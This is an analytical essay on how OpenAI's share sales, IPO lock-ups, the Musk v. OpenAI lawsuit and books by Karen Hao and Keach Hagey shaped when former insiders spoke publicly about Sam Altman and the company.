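In OpenAI's early share sales, former employees could sell only after current employees, and their limit was a fifth as high. Those who had joined a competitor were excluded from the tender offer and had to sell separately, either to OpenAI or to an investor it had approved. OpenAI explained that the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which in the past had included detailed financial data and unannounced dealings with Microsoft.

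Even former employees who signed the exit papers could take part in future sales only if they complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". This wording could discourage criticism even if the company never enforced it, because a former employee could not tell whether OpenAI would count a critical post as a breach, and might find out only at the next sale, perhaps a year later.

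Some former OpenAI staff feared that the company could still retaliate against them by excluding them from tender offers. In late May 2024, days after OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel vested equity, one of them wrote to ask whether it would ever exclude people from these sales, and in what circumstances. He said that he and others could not yet feel "safe from retaliation". He had received no reply when CNBC published its article in June.

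Another clause let the company buy out former employees at any time at "fair market value". This alarmed them because, each time they received units, they had declared to the tax authorities that the units' fair market value was zero. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell for nothing and had offered all eligible current and former staff the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. The statement did not specify who was eligible, though CNBC described no case in which OpenAI had excluded a critic.

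Later that month OpenAI changed its rules, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* reported. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people at competitors could join the tender offer. The company also promised not to enforce the buyout clause. Current staff's one remaining advantage was priority when people wanted to sell more than investors would buy.

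The SoftBank sale six months later followed the new rules. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, appeared to qualify. If OpenAI's chief competitors could sell their shares, an ordinary critic had less reason to expect to be excluded.

OpenAI still controlled some other uses of equity. It had let current employees give shares to charity, which brings tax advantages, but its new rules did not mention donations. Field reports in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that staff then waited years for another chance. OpenAI also still decides whether and when to hold a sale, which affects everyone with shares, not only its critics.

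A fear of exclusion from share sales is therefore a plausible reason for silence before June 2024, and a weaker one since.

### The sale pending in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, the share sale valuing the company at $86 billion was in its final stages and could have closed as early as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected no sale, or one at a lower price. By Saturday night the sale appeared safe again, because staff were working to bring back Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had resigned in protest.

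Staff could therefore see within about a day and a half that their money probably depended on Altman's return. Under the usual cap, a current employee with enough vested stock could receive up to $10 million. On the Monday, nearly everyone at the company signed the letter demanding that the directors reinstate him.

The sale gave many of these people a motive to sign, but we cannot tell from it why each of them did. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or fear for their jobs, and others to avoid being among the few who refused. If the two-year rule of the later sales already applied, staff hired since late 2021 had nothing to sell in that round, yet 97% of the company signed. These newer staff still had money at risk, because the collapse of OpenAI would have made their shares worthless. So few people refused that nobody can compare those who stood to gain from the sale with those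 who did not.

The sale may also have affected who explained the dismissal. Anyone who came forward that week with evidence against Altman would have endangered a payment that hundreds of colleagues expected soon. This may be partly why Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati stayed silent, though legal advice or hope of a settlement could also explain it.

The deal eventually went through at the price set before the crisis. The sellers lost some weeks, but no money.

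### Why a seller may still keep quiet

Caps on share sales leave the largest holders with most of their stock. Someone with $100 million of OpenAI shares could sell at most $30 million in October 2025, leaving $70 million. If the remaining shares rose in line with the company's valuation, they would have been worth about $119 million by August 2026, more than the whole holding was worth before the sale.

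| Share sale | Valuation at the sale | Later valuation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 to March 2024 | $86 billion | $852 billion, August 2026 | 9.9 |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $157 billion | $852 billion, August 2026 | 5.4 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $852 billion, August 2026 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1.5 trillion, November 2026 | 24 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $350 billion | $1.5 trillion, November 2026 | 4.3 |

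These ratios overstate the gain on each share, because a company's valuation also rises when it issues new shares for cash. But people who sold some of their shares and kept the rest usually had more money in the company a year later than on the day of the sale. Those who waited for cash before speaking would therefore still have had an interest in a high share price.

This interest should discourage speech only if the speaker expects to lower the share price. If a disclosure took 1% off OpenAI's value, someone with $30 million of its stock would lose $300,000, and someone with $700,000 would lose $7,000. Most critical posts probably have no measurable effect on the price. Loyalty to colleagues could matter more than a holder's own loss, because everyone else with shares would lose 1% too.

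Andrew Ho had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares when he publicly called AI labs overvalued. He left his research job there on 29 July 2026, after eight months. The next morning, he advised his former colleagues on X to sell in tender offers if they could. He thought the valuation could plausibly halve after a listing but was unlikely to double. In *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026), he said he could not legally sell his own shares until OpenAI had listed and the lock-up had ended.

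Ho therefore spoke within a day of leaving, before selling these shares and even though his comments could lower their price. His case shows that insiders do not always wait for cash before speaking. But he did not accuse OpenAI of misconduct. He mostly criticised the industry's spending, and came closest to an insider account when he said that colleagues felt safe because they expected AI systems to start improving themselves. He was also founding a company to sell training data to AI labs, which gave him a commercial interest in his argument that the next advances will come from tasks whose results are hard to check.

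His case shows that someone can hold a stake of this size and still criticise the company's price. It is much weaker evidence that an employee with many millions in shares would reveal something discreditable.

### Lock-ups and quiet periods

A stock market listing, or initial public offering, allows a company's shares to be traded publicly, but staff usually cannot sell straight away. They agree to a lock-up, often about six months long, so that a rush of sales does not depress the price. Even without a lock-up, US rules make holders of some employee shares wait 90 days after the date of the prospectus (the document that describes the offering to investors), according to the law firm Cooley's model prospectus.

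Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 and expected trading to begin on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the valuation as $1.5 trillion. That figure must include shares the company has promised but not yet issued, since the 13.4 billion already issued are worth only $1.1 trillion at that price. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each.

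Little of this stock could be sold on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the prospectus's schedule for share sales. Current and former staff, along with directors and officers who are not founders, could sell up to 315 million shares immediately, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. The lock-up ends on 15 December for about 303 million more shares, including those of other holders, and on 5 January for the same number. Releases of 353 million shares each follow on 19 January and 2 February, then one of 1.7 billion after the annual results. Further releases run through the next year.

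In early December 2026, an Anthropic employee may have sold some shares but is probably still waiting to sell most of them, so an insider who wants cash before speaking has no single date to wait for.

Anthropic also considered requiring ordinary staff to sell through trading plans set up in advance, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Such plans exist because US law restricts trading on important information that the public does not have. The law also makes it risky for an insider who discovers serious wrongdoing to sell shares before revealing it. Some participants in the whistleblowing experiment by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson appeared to have been thinking of selling first and reporting afterwards. A preset plan reduces the risk, but the seller has to choose the dates before knowing what there will be to reveal.

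During the quiet period before a listing, securities law limits what the company itself may say, so that it does not promote its shares before investors can study the prospectus. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, it cited the rule that permits such brief notices and said only that it had not yet set the price or number of shares.

The quiet-period limits apply to the company and those who speak for it. They do not bar former employees from criticising it, although a cautious legal department may tell current staff to say little. Jacob Coxon posted his warning on 8 September, more than three months after the draft filing. The full filing was public by 26 October, when *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported on it. Evan Hubinger, still an Anthropic employee, publicly agreed with Coxon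 during the same period. Both spoke despite the quiet period, but it is still a reason not to read a company's short reply to an accusation as an admission.

OpenAI remains private. It announced a confidential IPO filing in June 2026, and in August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported that by early November Brockman was saying the company expected to be ready in 2027. On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the listing in the first half of that year.

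The same article reported that OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking from investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because demand had fallen short. Even the lower target is well above the $852 billion valuation at which staff sold shares in August, so they may have sold too early. If OpenAI lists in June 2027 with a six-month lock-up, Ho will have to wait until that December to sell.

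## Lawsuits, depositions and trial testimony

A company chooses when its staff can sell shares, but once it is sued, the court's timetable also affects when insiders speak. At first a lawsuit tends to keep them quiet, because lawyers warn possible witnesses that the other side can quote their public statements against them. Later, the same people may have to answer questions under oath that they have avoided for years.

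Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024. By the time the jury gave its verdict in May 2026, at least three of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman had explained under oath why they did it.

### How sworn testimony reaches the public

Before a trial, during a stage called discovery, each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other. Each side can also use a subpoena, a binding order to give evidence, to get them from outsiders such as former employees. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks being held in contempt of court, and a promise of confidentiality to a former employer is not normally an excuse.

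Most of this material starts out private. A protective order lets lawyers mark a transcript as confidential. As Ilya Sutskever's deposition began, his lawyers marked the transcript "attorneys' eyes only," a label that usually keeps it even from the parties to the lawsuit. The lawyers had also agreed that the other side would return its copies of his 52-page memo about Altman within three days.

Public access to a deposition transcript depends on how the lawyers and the judge use it. In an opinion on a news organisation's request for deposition transcripts, the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that the public's right of access is strongest for material that a judge considers in making a decision, particularly trial material. Showing a document in open court ends its confidentiality, but lodging a transcript with the court does not by itself make it public.

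That opinion concerns Delaware's courts, but Musk sued in California. Federal judges there can change a protective order even after a case has settled and closed, according to *Anoke v. Twitter Order* (2024), which cites an earlier dispute about deposition transcripts. A settlement may therefore only delay the public release of an insider's account.

### The former employees' brief

Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman had promised to keep it a non-profit and then enriched themselves by building a business. He filed his first complaint in a California state court on 29 February 2024 and on 11 June asked to drop it, according to filings listed under the LessWrong post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*. Later that year he filed a new suit in federal court, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

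The first insiders to come forward in the case did so voluntarily. On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked the court to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees as *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"), outsiders who offer a judge help with a case. Most of the twelve had worked on safety or policy. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the exit agreement.

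Todor Markov made the harshest criticisms in a declaration that accompanied the brief. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Markov also described OpenAI's charter, its published promise to develop AI for everyone's benefit, as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company.

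Markov made his accusation about 11 months after Altman denied, in May 2024, knowing of the threat to equity. By then Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor. But he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. He may have sold some shares in the December 2024 sale, but his remaining shares still gave him a reason to stay quiet, and no subpoena forced him to speak. His case therefore counts against the idea that insiders stay quiet until they have sold their shares.

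The judge refused the brief. She wrote in a footnote, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. She was then deciding whether to dismiss some of Musk's claims. At that stage, a court assumes the factual allegations are true and considers only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. One LessWrong commenter explained that if Musk wanted the employees' facts in the case, his lawyers could call the employees as witnesses, and OpenAI could then cross-examine them.

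The refusal therefore gave no indication of whether Markov was right. It also came too late to keep his accusations from the public, because reporters had covered them on the day of the filing.

### From the depositions to the trial

In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who handled disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's brief dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). The decision was not an obvious one, since Musk's complaint was about a charity and its money, and the dismissal was only indirectly relevant to it. When Sutskever's lawyer later objected to questions about how the board had acted, OpenAI's lawyer replied that the magistrate had found the events of November 2023 relevant. If Hixson had ruled the other way, Sutskever might still not have explained his vote.

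At his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever withheld the value of his OpenAI shares and a second memo he had written for the board, which criticised Brockman. By 18 October Judge Hixson had ordered him to produce the memo and sit for another deposition about his stake. Sutskever's side argued that Musk's lawyers should have asked for the memo earlier. Hixson answered that they could not have known a copy survived, because the public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting", according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025).

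CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* reported that Sutskever continued to resist the order, calling it "clearly erroneous" and claiming a constitutional right to financial privacy. He offered to let lawyers inspect the memo under strict confidentiality and to answer a narrow set of questions by video. Musk's lawyers asked Hixson to start contempt proceedings. Hixson declined because his order had set no firm deadline, and he gave Sutskever until 5 November. On 31 October, MLex (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had upheld the order to produce the memo.

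Parts of the October transcript became public during this dispute, possibly because lawyers who argue about a deposition usually file extracts from it.

OpenAI's fifth staff share sale also took place that October, but he spoke because Musk's lawyers had subpoenaed him, and he then fought to say less. Anyone testing the money hypothesis on dates alone might wrongly count him as an insider who had waited for cash, because he was a major shareholder and spoke in the month of a big sale.

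The next large release of evidence came in January 2026. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, wrote on 16 January that thousands of pages had become public the week before. They included parts of the 2025 depositions of Sutskever, Altman, Brockman, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Mira Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. On 15 January, Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI and Microsoft's last attempt to avoid a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The lawyers had presumably filed many of these pages while arguing over whether the case needed a trial.

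| Date | Step in the case | Insider accounts that became public |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Musk's first complaint | None |
| 11 April 2025 | Former employees' brief | Markov's declaration |
| 1 October 2025 | Sutskever's deposition | None for about a month |
| Early January 2026 | Release of thousands of pages | Parts of at least seven depositions |
| Late April to mid-May 2026 | Trial | Live and recorded testimony |
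| 18 May 2026 | Verdict | None |

Toner and McCauley gave their depositions in 2025, but the public could not read them until almost 26 months after the dismissal. As independent directors without equity, they had no vesting date or share sale to wait for.

### What the witnesses said about Altman's candour

McCauley's deposition, which Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes at length, gave particulars of the board's charge that Altman was not consistently candid. She agreed that six matters had counted against Altman:

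- He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that the safety board, a joint body that reviewed new models, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that body's review.
- He did not tell the directors before the release of ChatGPT.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
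- He misrepresented the legal department as having told him that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

In video testimony, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In one example from her deposition, Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to suggest that Adam D'Angelo should leave it because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company sold a product that used other firms' AI models, but the directors had agreed that only close involvement with a company training rival models would disqualify someone. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise the company more actively.

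She also said that the directors learned by chance that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, although he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Some investors had asked D'Angelo about the fund at a dinner, and the directors learned who owned it from the emails that followed. Altman also wanted to donate several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. The independent directors objected, and he dropped the idea. He had told them about the donation in advance, so this episode bears more on his respect for their independence than on his honesty.

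Jurors heard Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May. She said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others, and that he undermined her as technology chief. Her testimony supports the directors' complaint about Altman, but not their decision to remove him. She had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported.

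Sutskever testified on 11 May and confirmed his memo's charges, including that Altman set executives against each other. He said such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters. He also criticised the directors he had voted with, saying they had rushed the process, lacked experience and taken legal advice that "wasn't very good".

Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board. Her account agrees with Toner's and McCauley's, but she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so it adds less support than a neutral witness's would.

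Much of this was already public when the jury heard it. Toner had told the ChatGPT story in her 2024 interview, a newspaper article of March 2025 had covered Sutskever's wait for a more favourable board, and his deposition had made the memo's main charge public that autumn. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* called the dismissal "well-covered". The case mostly added detail and attribution. Murati herself now spoke about Altman's conduct, and McCauley's list turned a general charge into six claims that someone with access to OpenAI's records could check. Sutskever also confirmed that, after the dismissal, the remaining directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

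Altman rejected the testimony depicting him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury on 12 May (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's dismissal, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members" and that he had recused himself from approving a 2024 deal with Reddit because he owned part of the company.

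Taylor could describe only how Altman behaved after the dismissal, and his praise does not contradict anything McCauley listed. McCauley said in her deposition that she had worried Taylor could not be disinterested, because Altman had proposed him as a director and, as she remembered it, Taylor had mentioned knowing Altman for a very long time. Nadella, whose company had invested billions, said he "never got clarity" about what the board had meant by lack of candour.

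### What the witnesses stood to gain or lose

Lawyers may ask witnesses about money because it could bias their testimony, so the trial revealed the size of several fortunes that had been private. Brockman disclosed a stake of almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer then asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Sutskever said his stake was worth about $7 billion. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, confirmed under cross-examination that his was worth more than $10 million.

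Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay about $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. If OpenAI had paid all of it, and its $852 billion valuation had fallen by the same amount, each shareholder's stake would have lost about 18% of its value.

| Witness | Stake in OpenAI | Loss at 18% | Other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Almost $30 billion | About $5.3 billion | Defendant and OpenAI's president |
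| Ilya Sutskever | About $7 billion | About $1.2 billion | Runs a competing AI company |
| Joshua Achiam | More than $10 million | More than $1.8 million | Works at OpenAI |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | None | None | Left the board when Altman returned |

Achiam's testimony favored OpenAI, as one would expect given his shares. He said that at a staff meeting in February 2018 Musk had wanted to pursue powerful AI in a rush, and that when Achiam called this reckless, Musk "snapped and called me a jackass". A joke trophy with a golden jackass on it, which colleagues later gave him, is better evidence of the exchange than his word alone. OpenAI's lawyers displayed the trophy in court, although the judge declined to admit it into evidence.

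Sutskever's figures are harder to interpret. Texts among Altman, Nadella and OpenAI's Brad Lightcap imply that his vested shares were worth about $4 billion in November 2023, when the pending share sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion. That would be nearly 5% of the company. By November 2025 he put his stake at about $5 billion, only 1% of a company that investors had just valued at $500 billion. Issuing shares to new investors dilutes existing stakes, but hardly by that much. He may have sold shares, or the two figures may measure different things. He testified that the amount and value of his interest had grown since he left in May 2024, so a large sale after he left is unlikely.

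It would help to know, because someone who had already taken billions in cash would have less reason to protect the rest.

Musk's lawyers argued that Sutskever's shares gave him a reason to favour OpenAI and asked the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, to treat him as a hostile witness. Lawyers normally cannot ask a witness they called leading questions, which suggest the answer, unless the judge finds the witness hostile. Gonzalez Rogers refused, but she gave the lawyers on both sides extra leeway in questioning Sutskever because of his "unique position".

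Sutskever also said in the deposition that he was unsure who paid his lawyers. He said he had received no bills and thought OpenAI was probably paying, because he did not know who else it could be. Companies often cover the legal costs of former directors and officers, so this would not by itself suggest anything improper. He said nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers, and one of them accused OpenAI's lawyer of "bordering on harassing the witness". But OpenAI was probably paying the lawyer who decided which questions he would answer about his OpenAI shares.

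### Sutskever and the simple incentive story

Although Sutskever had $7 billion of OpenAI stock, he gave evidence that, in WIRED's account, strengthened Musk's argument that Altman, the chief executive, was the wrong person to lead the company. He also helped OpenAI's defence by testifying that Musk had never negotiated any special promises when he funded the non-profit, and that its leaders had agreed that it should become a for-profit company because donations could not pay for the computers they needed.

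Someone who thinks financial incentives explain Sutskever's testimony could distinguish between Altman and OpenAI. Musk's claim to the money depended on the alleged promises, and Sutskever's evidence about those promises protected his own shares. Criticising Altman threatened their value much less, and a shareholder who distrusts the chief executive may even expect to gain from his removal. This explanation fits the testimony well, but it was available only after Sutskever had testified. If he had praised Altman, people would have attributed that to his shares too.

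He also had little freedom to say anything else. The lawyers already had his memo and could have read it back to him if he had denied his old opinion of Altman. Testimony under those conditions shows what a witness will admit when he has to, but very little about what he would have volunteered.

His conduct in November 2023 is more informative. He voted to dismiss Altman while he owned shares worth billions and colleagues were about to sell theirs. In the deposition, he said that on the day after the vote he had not been worried about losing his equity. He testified that he changed sides within days because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. A founder who loved the company and a large shareholder would both have feared that, and nothing in his testimony separates the two motives.

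Some witnesses also had interests on the other side. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025, and Murati has founded her own AI company. Both could benefit if customers or recruits lost faith in Altman. Toner and McCauley, who had neither shares in OpenAI nor a rival laboratory, made much the same complaints. Their agreement supports Sutskever's and Murati's accounts, but less than it seems to, because much of the written evidence came from Murati.

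### What questioning under oath adds, and what it leaves out

A witness who lies under oath commits a crime, unlike someone who lies to a podcaster. Opposing lawyers can also test the witness's answers against documents the witness didn't choose. Musk's lawyers could read Brockman's 2017 journal aloud to him, and few people would give a reporter their private journal.

Evidence from one lawsuit can also pass to another. In March 2026 a judge in the copyright cases against OpenAI over books and newspapers ordered it to produce the same journal, which had come to light through Musk's suit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The company must also give the copyright plaintiffs the depositions from Musk's case, as MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* reported. Testimony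 that stayed private in Musk's Oakland case may therefore become public through the copyright cases.

But lawyers choose their questions to help win the case. The lawyer questioning McCauley, for example, described each of the six matters and asked whether it had been a factor, and she mostly answered yes. Her answers were sworn, but the wording of the list is largely the lawyer's, and she might have ranked or phrased the items quite differently. On the first, she said only that the failure to add new members had "exacerbated our concerns". On the last, she added that the directors had seen screenshots, which is narrower than saying she knew what the legal department had told Altman.

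Both sides can use the same recorded deposition. Jurors first heard Murati testify about Altman's deceptions. OpenAI later closed its case by playing depositions from her and McCauley to show that the company's leaders thought huge outside investment was necessary. Someone who read about only one of those days would get a very incomplete idea of what either woman thinks.

Judges further limit what testimony covers. Gonzalez Rogers kept Musk's ketamine use out of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. When Altman said that Musk had tried to kill OpenAI's charity "I guess twice", she struck the remark from the record. These rulings keep a trial fair and short, but they exclude answers that a historian of OpenAI might want.

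When a lawyer says "object to form", the witness normally still answers, and a judge can rule on the objection later. Gaps in the testimony come from instructions not to answer, such as those about Sutskever's shares, and from limited time. Sutskever's lawyer would not make him available for more than seven hours and repeatedly called OpenAI's detailed questions about the memo a waste of time.

A company can make the gaps in testimony worse. In the copyright cases, OpenAI sent an employee, Vinnie Monaco, to testify on its behalf. The judge found that he was not properly prepared and that his answers and the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the examination.

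Readers see only part of what a witness said. The version of Sutskever's transcript that circulated in late 2025 starts at page 128 and skips from page 132 to 166 and from 169 to 300. Each side also publishes the extracts that suit it. After Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's journal in a court filing, OpenAI replied with *The truth Elon left out*, which set the lawyers' quotations beside longer passages.

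### The verdict, and the question it left open

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have departed from it, but she adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

By law, Musk had three years to sue. Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* reported that the jury found he had known of the conduct he complained about as far back as 2021, and that the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this. Musk had argued that his concerns fully formed only in 2023, after Microsoft's large investments. According to Al Jazeera's *Musk vs Altman*, the defence pointed to 2017 discussions of a for-profit arm and to documents about it that Altman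 had sent Musk in 2018.

Earlier that month the judge had said that the trial, like many, came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). In the end, the jurors had to decide only what Musk had known and when. The verdict form shows that they answered questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

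The verdict therefore does not clear Altman of misleading the directors, and it gives no reason to doubt those who testified that he did. A complete victory for Musk would not have settled that question either, because he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity and him as its funder. The jury could have agreed with him while believing that Altman had been fully open with his board, or rejected his claims while believing that Altman had misled it.

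Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, thought his chances were poor. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, he said that appeals over time limits are very rare because the rule is usually clear. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. If Musk won the appeal, he would still need another trial to prove his allegations, and the witnesses would be describing events even further in the past.

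State attorneys general have since also sued OpenAI, and their suits could compel insiders to testify too. Their testimony may take a while to come out. Sutskever gave his deposition 19 months after Musk first sued, and most of the other testimony came out later.

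## Books and their publication schedules

Unlike a lawyer with a subpoena, an author has to persuade insiders to talk. Those who agree may do so within days of the events, but the public has to wait until the author finishes the book and the publisher releases it. Two histories of OpenAI came out on 20 May 2025, eighteen months after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Some of their sources had probably been talking for much of that time.

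### How a book sets the date

Writers usually sell a proposal for a book like this to a publisher and then interview people for a year or more. Insiders at a private company often insist on anonymity, and some make the writer promise to print nothing before the book comes out. Once there is a draft, the writer or hired fact-checkers confirm details with the sources and ask the people accused for a response. Most book publishers leave this checking to the writer, whereas magazines such as The New Yorker employ staff to do it. Lawyers then read the text for libel and may ask for a document or another witness to support a damaging claim. Editing, printing and shipping take several more months.

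Publishers also place excerpts in newspapers and magazines before a book's launch to build interest. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published an article from her book *The Optimist* in the Journal on 28 March 2025, 53 days before the book came out. Excerpts tend to contain the most newsworthy material, so an insider's best-known claim may be published sooner than the rest of the book.

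A book's publication date is a poor guide to when its sources decided to speak. On 19 November 2023, two days after Altman's dismissal, Karen Hao and a colleague published an article in The Atlantic based on conversations with ten current and former OpenAI employees. Hao's book *Empire of AI* followed in May 2025. Anything in the book from those conversations comes from people who spoke at the time, even though it was published 18 months later.

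An employee who talked to Hao that weekend took a risk while the $86 billion share sale was still pending, before receiving any money from it. Someone who looked only at the book's publication date would place the account after two share sales and might conclude, in line with the money hypothesis, that the employee had waited for cash.

Readers of a book rarely know when an anonymous source left the company, could sell shares or gave the interview. Hao interviewed some people repeatedly over several years, and she told Mashable that their language grew more religious as they were drawn further into the AI world (interview reproduced in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI*, 2025). An undated quotation from one of them could reflect their views before, during or long after the crisis.

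### Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*

Hao, a former software engineer, spent time in OpenAI's offices in 2019 for MIT Technology Review. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that the company refused to speak to her for three years after her critical profile appeared. She started thinking about a book in mid-2022 and decided to write it when ChatGPT came out late that year, she said in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*.

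OpenAI at first agreed to cooperate. Hao spent almost six months discussing interviews with its communications team, and during that time she hesitated to approach employees herself. She began to wonder whether OpenAI was using the offer to limit whom she contacted. When time ran short she emailed employees directly, and the company backed out and withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its headquarters. Hao's theory is that her emails frustrated the company, which could help other authors instead. The negotiations over official interviews delayed the unofficial ones, so some insiders may have spoken months later than they would have otherwise.

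She did more than 300 interviews with about 260 people. About 150 of these interviews were with some 90 current and former OpenAI staff, according to an interviewer's count in a transcript on Coconote, so she interviewed many of them more than once. She also had company memos and Slack messages.

Hao sets out her sourcing rules in an author's note. She put messages in quotation marks only if she had a copy or had found them in court papers. She reconstructed conversations from people's memories, notes made at the time and a few recordings. She or her fact-checkers asked most people who recalled a quotation to repeat it months later, to see whether it had changed. At least two people, or documents, support each scene at OpenAI. She also warns that naming someone does not mean she interviewed them.

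These rules are strict, but repeating a quotation consistently shows only that the memory is stable. Someone can misremember a remark the same way twice. Two people can also support a scene when one of them heard about it from the other.

Altman did not give Hao an interview, and OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment on the book, according to KALW's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book 'Empire of AI'* (2025). Before publication, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had participated in only two of the forthcoming books, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. He added that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things". He did not name Hao or give any examples, so readers could not check the accusation.

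In November 2025, after outside critics had examined the book's figures, Hao acknowledged its one large error, a mistake over units that made a Chilean data centre's water use appear about 1,000 times too high. The error has little bearing on what happened in OpenAI's boardroom. Outsiders could catch it because the figure came from records they could look up, but they cannot look up what Altman said in a meeting.

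### Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*

Hagey had the access that Hao lost. Altman cooperated with the book, according to a New York Times review by Tim Wu quoted on W. W. Norton's page for *The Optimist*. Hagey also drew on hundreds of interviews with Altman's friends, family, colleagues and investors, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. Her book is a biography, so many of these people knew Altman long before OpenAI and could say nothing about the company. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* describes the excerpt about the dismissal as based on dozens of interviews with insiders.

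A subject who cooperates can correct mistakes before publication and answer each charge, but he can also shape the story, and as an insider he has an interest in doing so. Transformer's *Book Review* compared the two histories and found that Hagey was sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, especially about OpenAI's exit agreements, while Hao presented that episode as another example of his lying.

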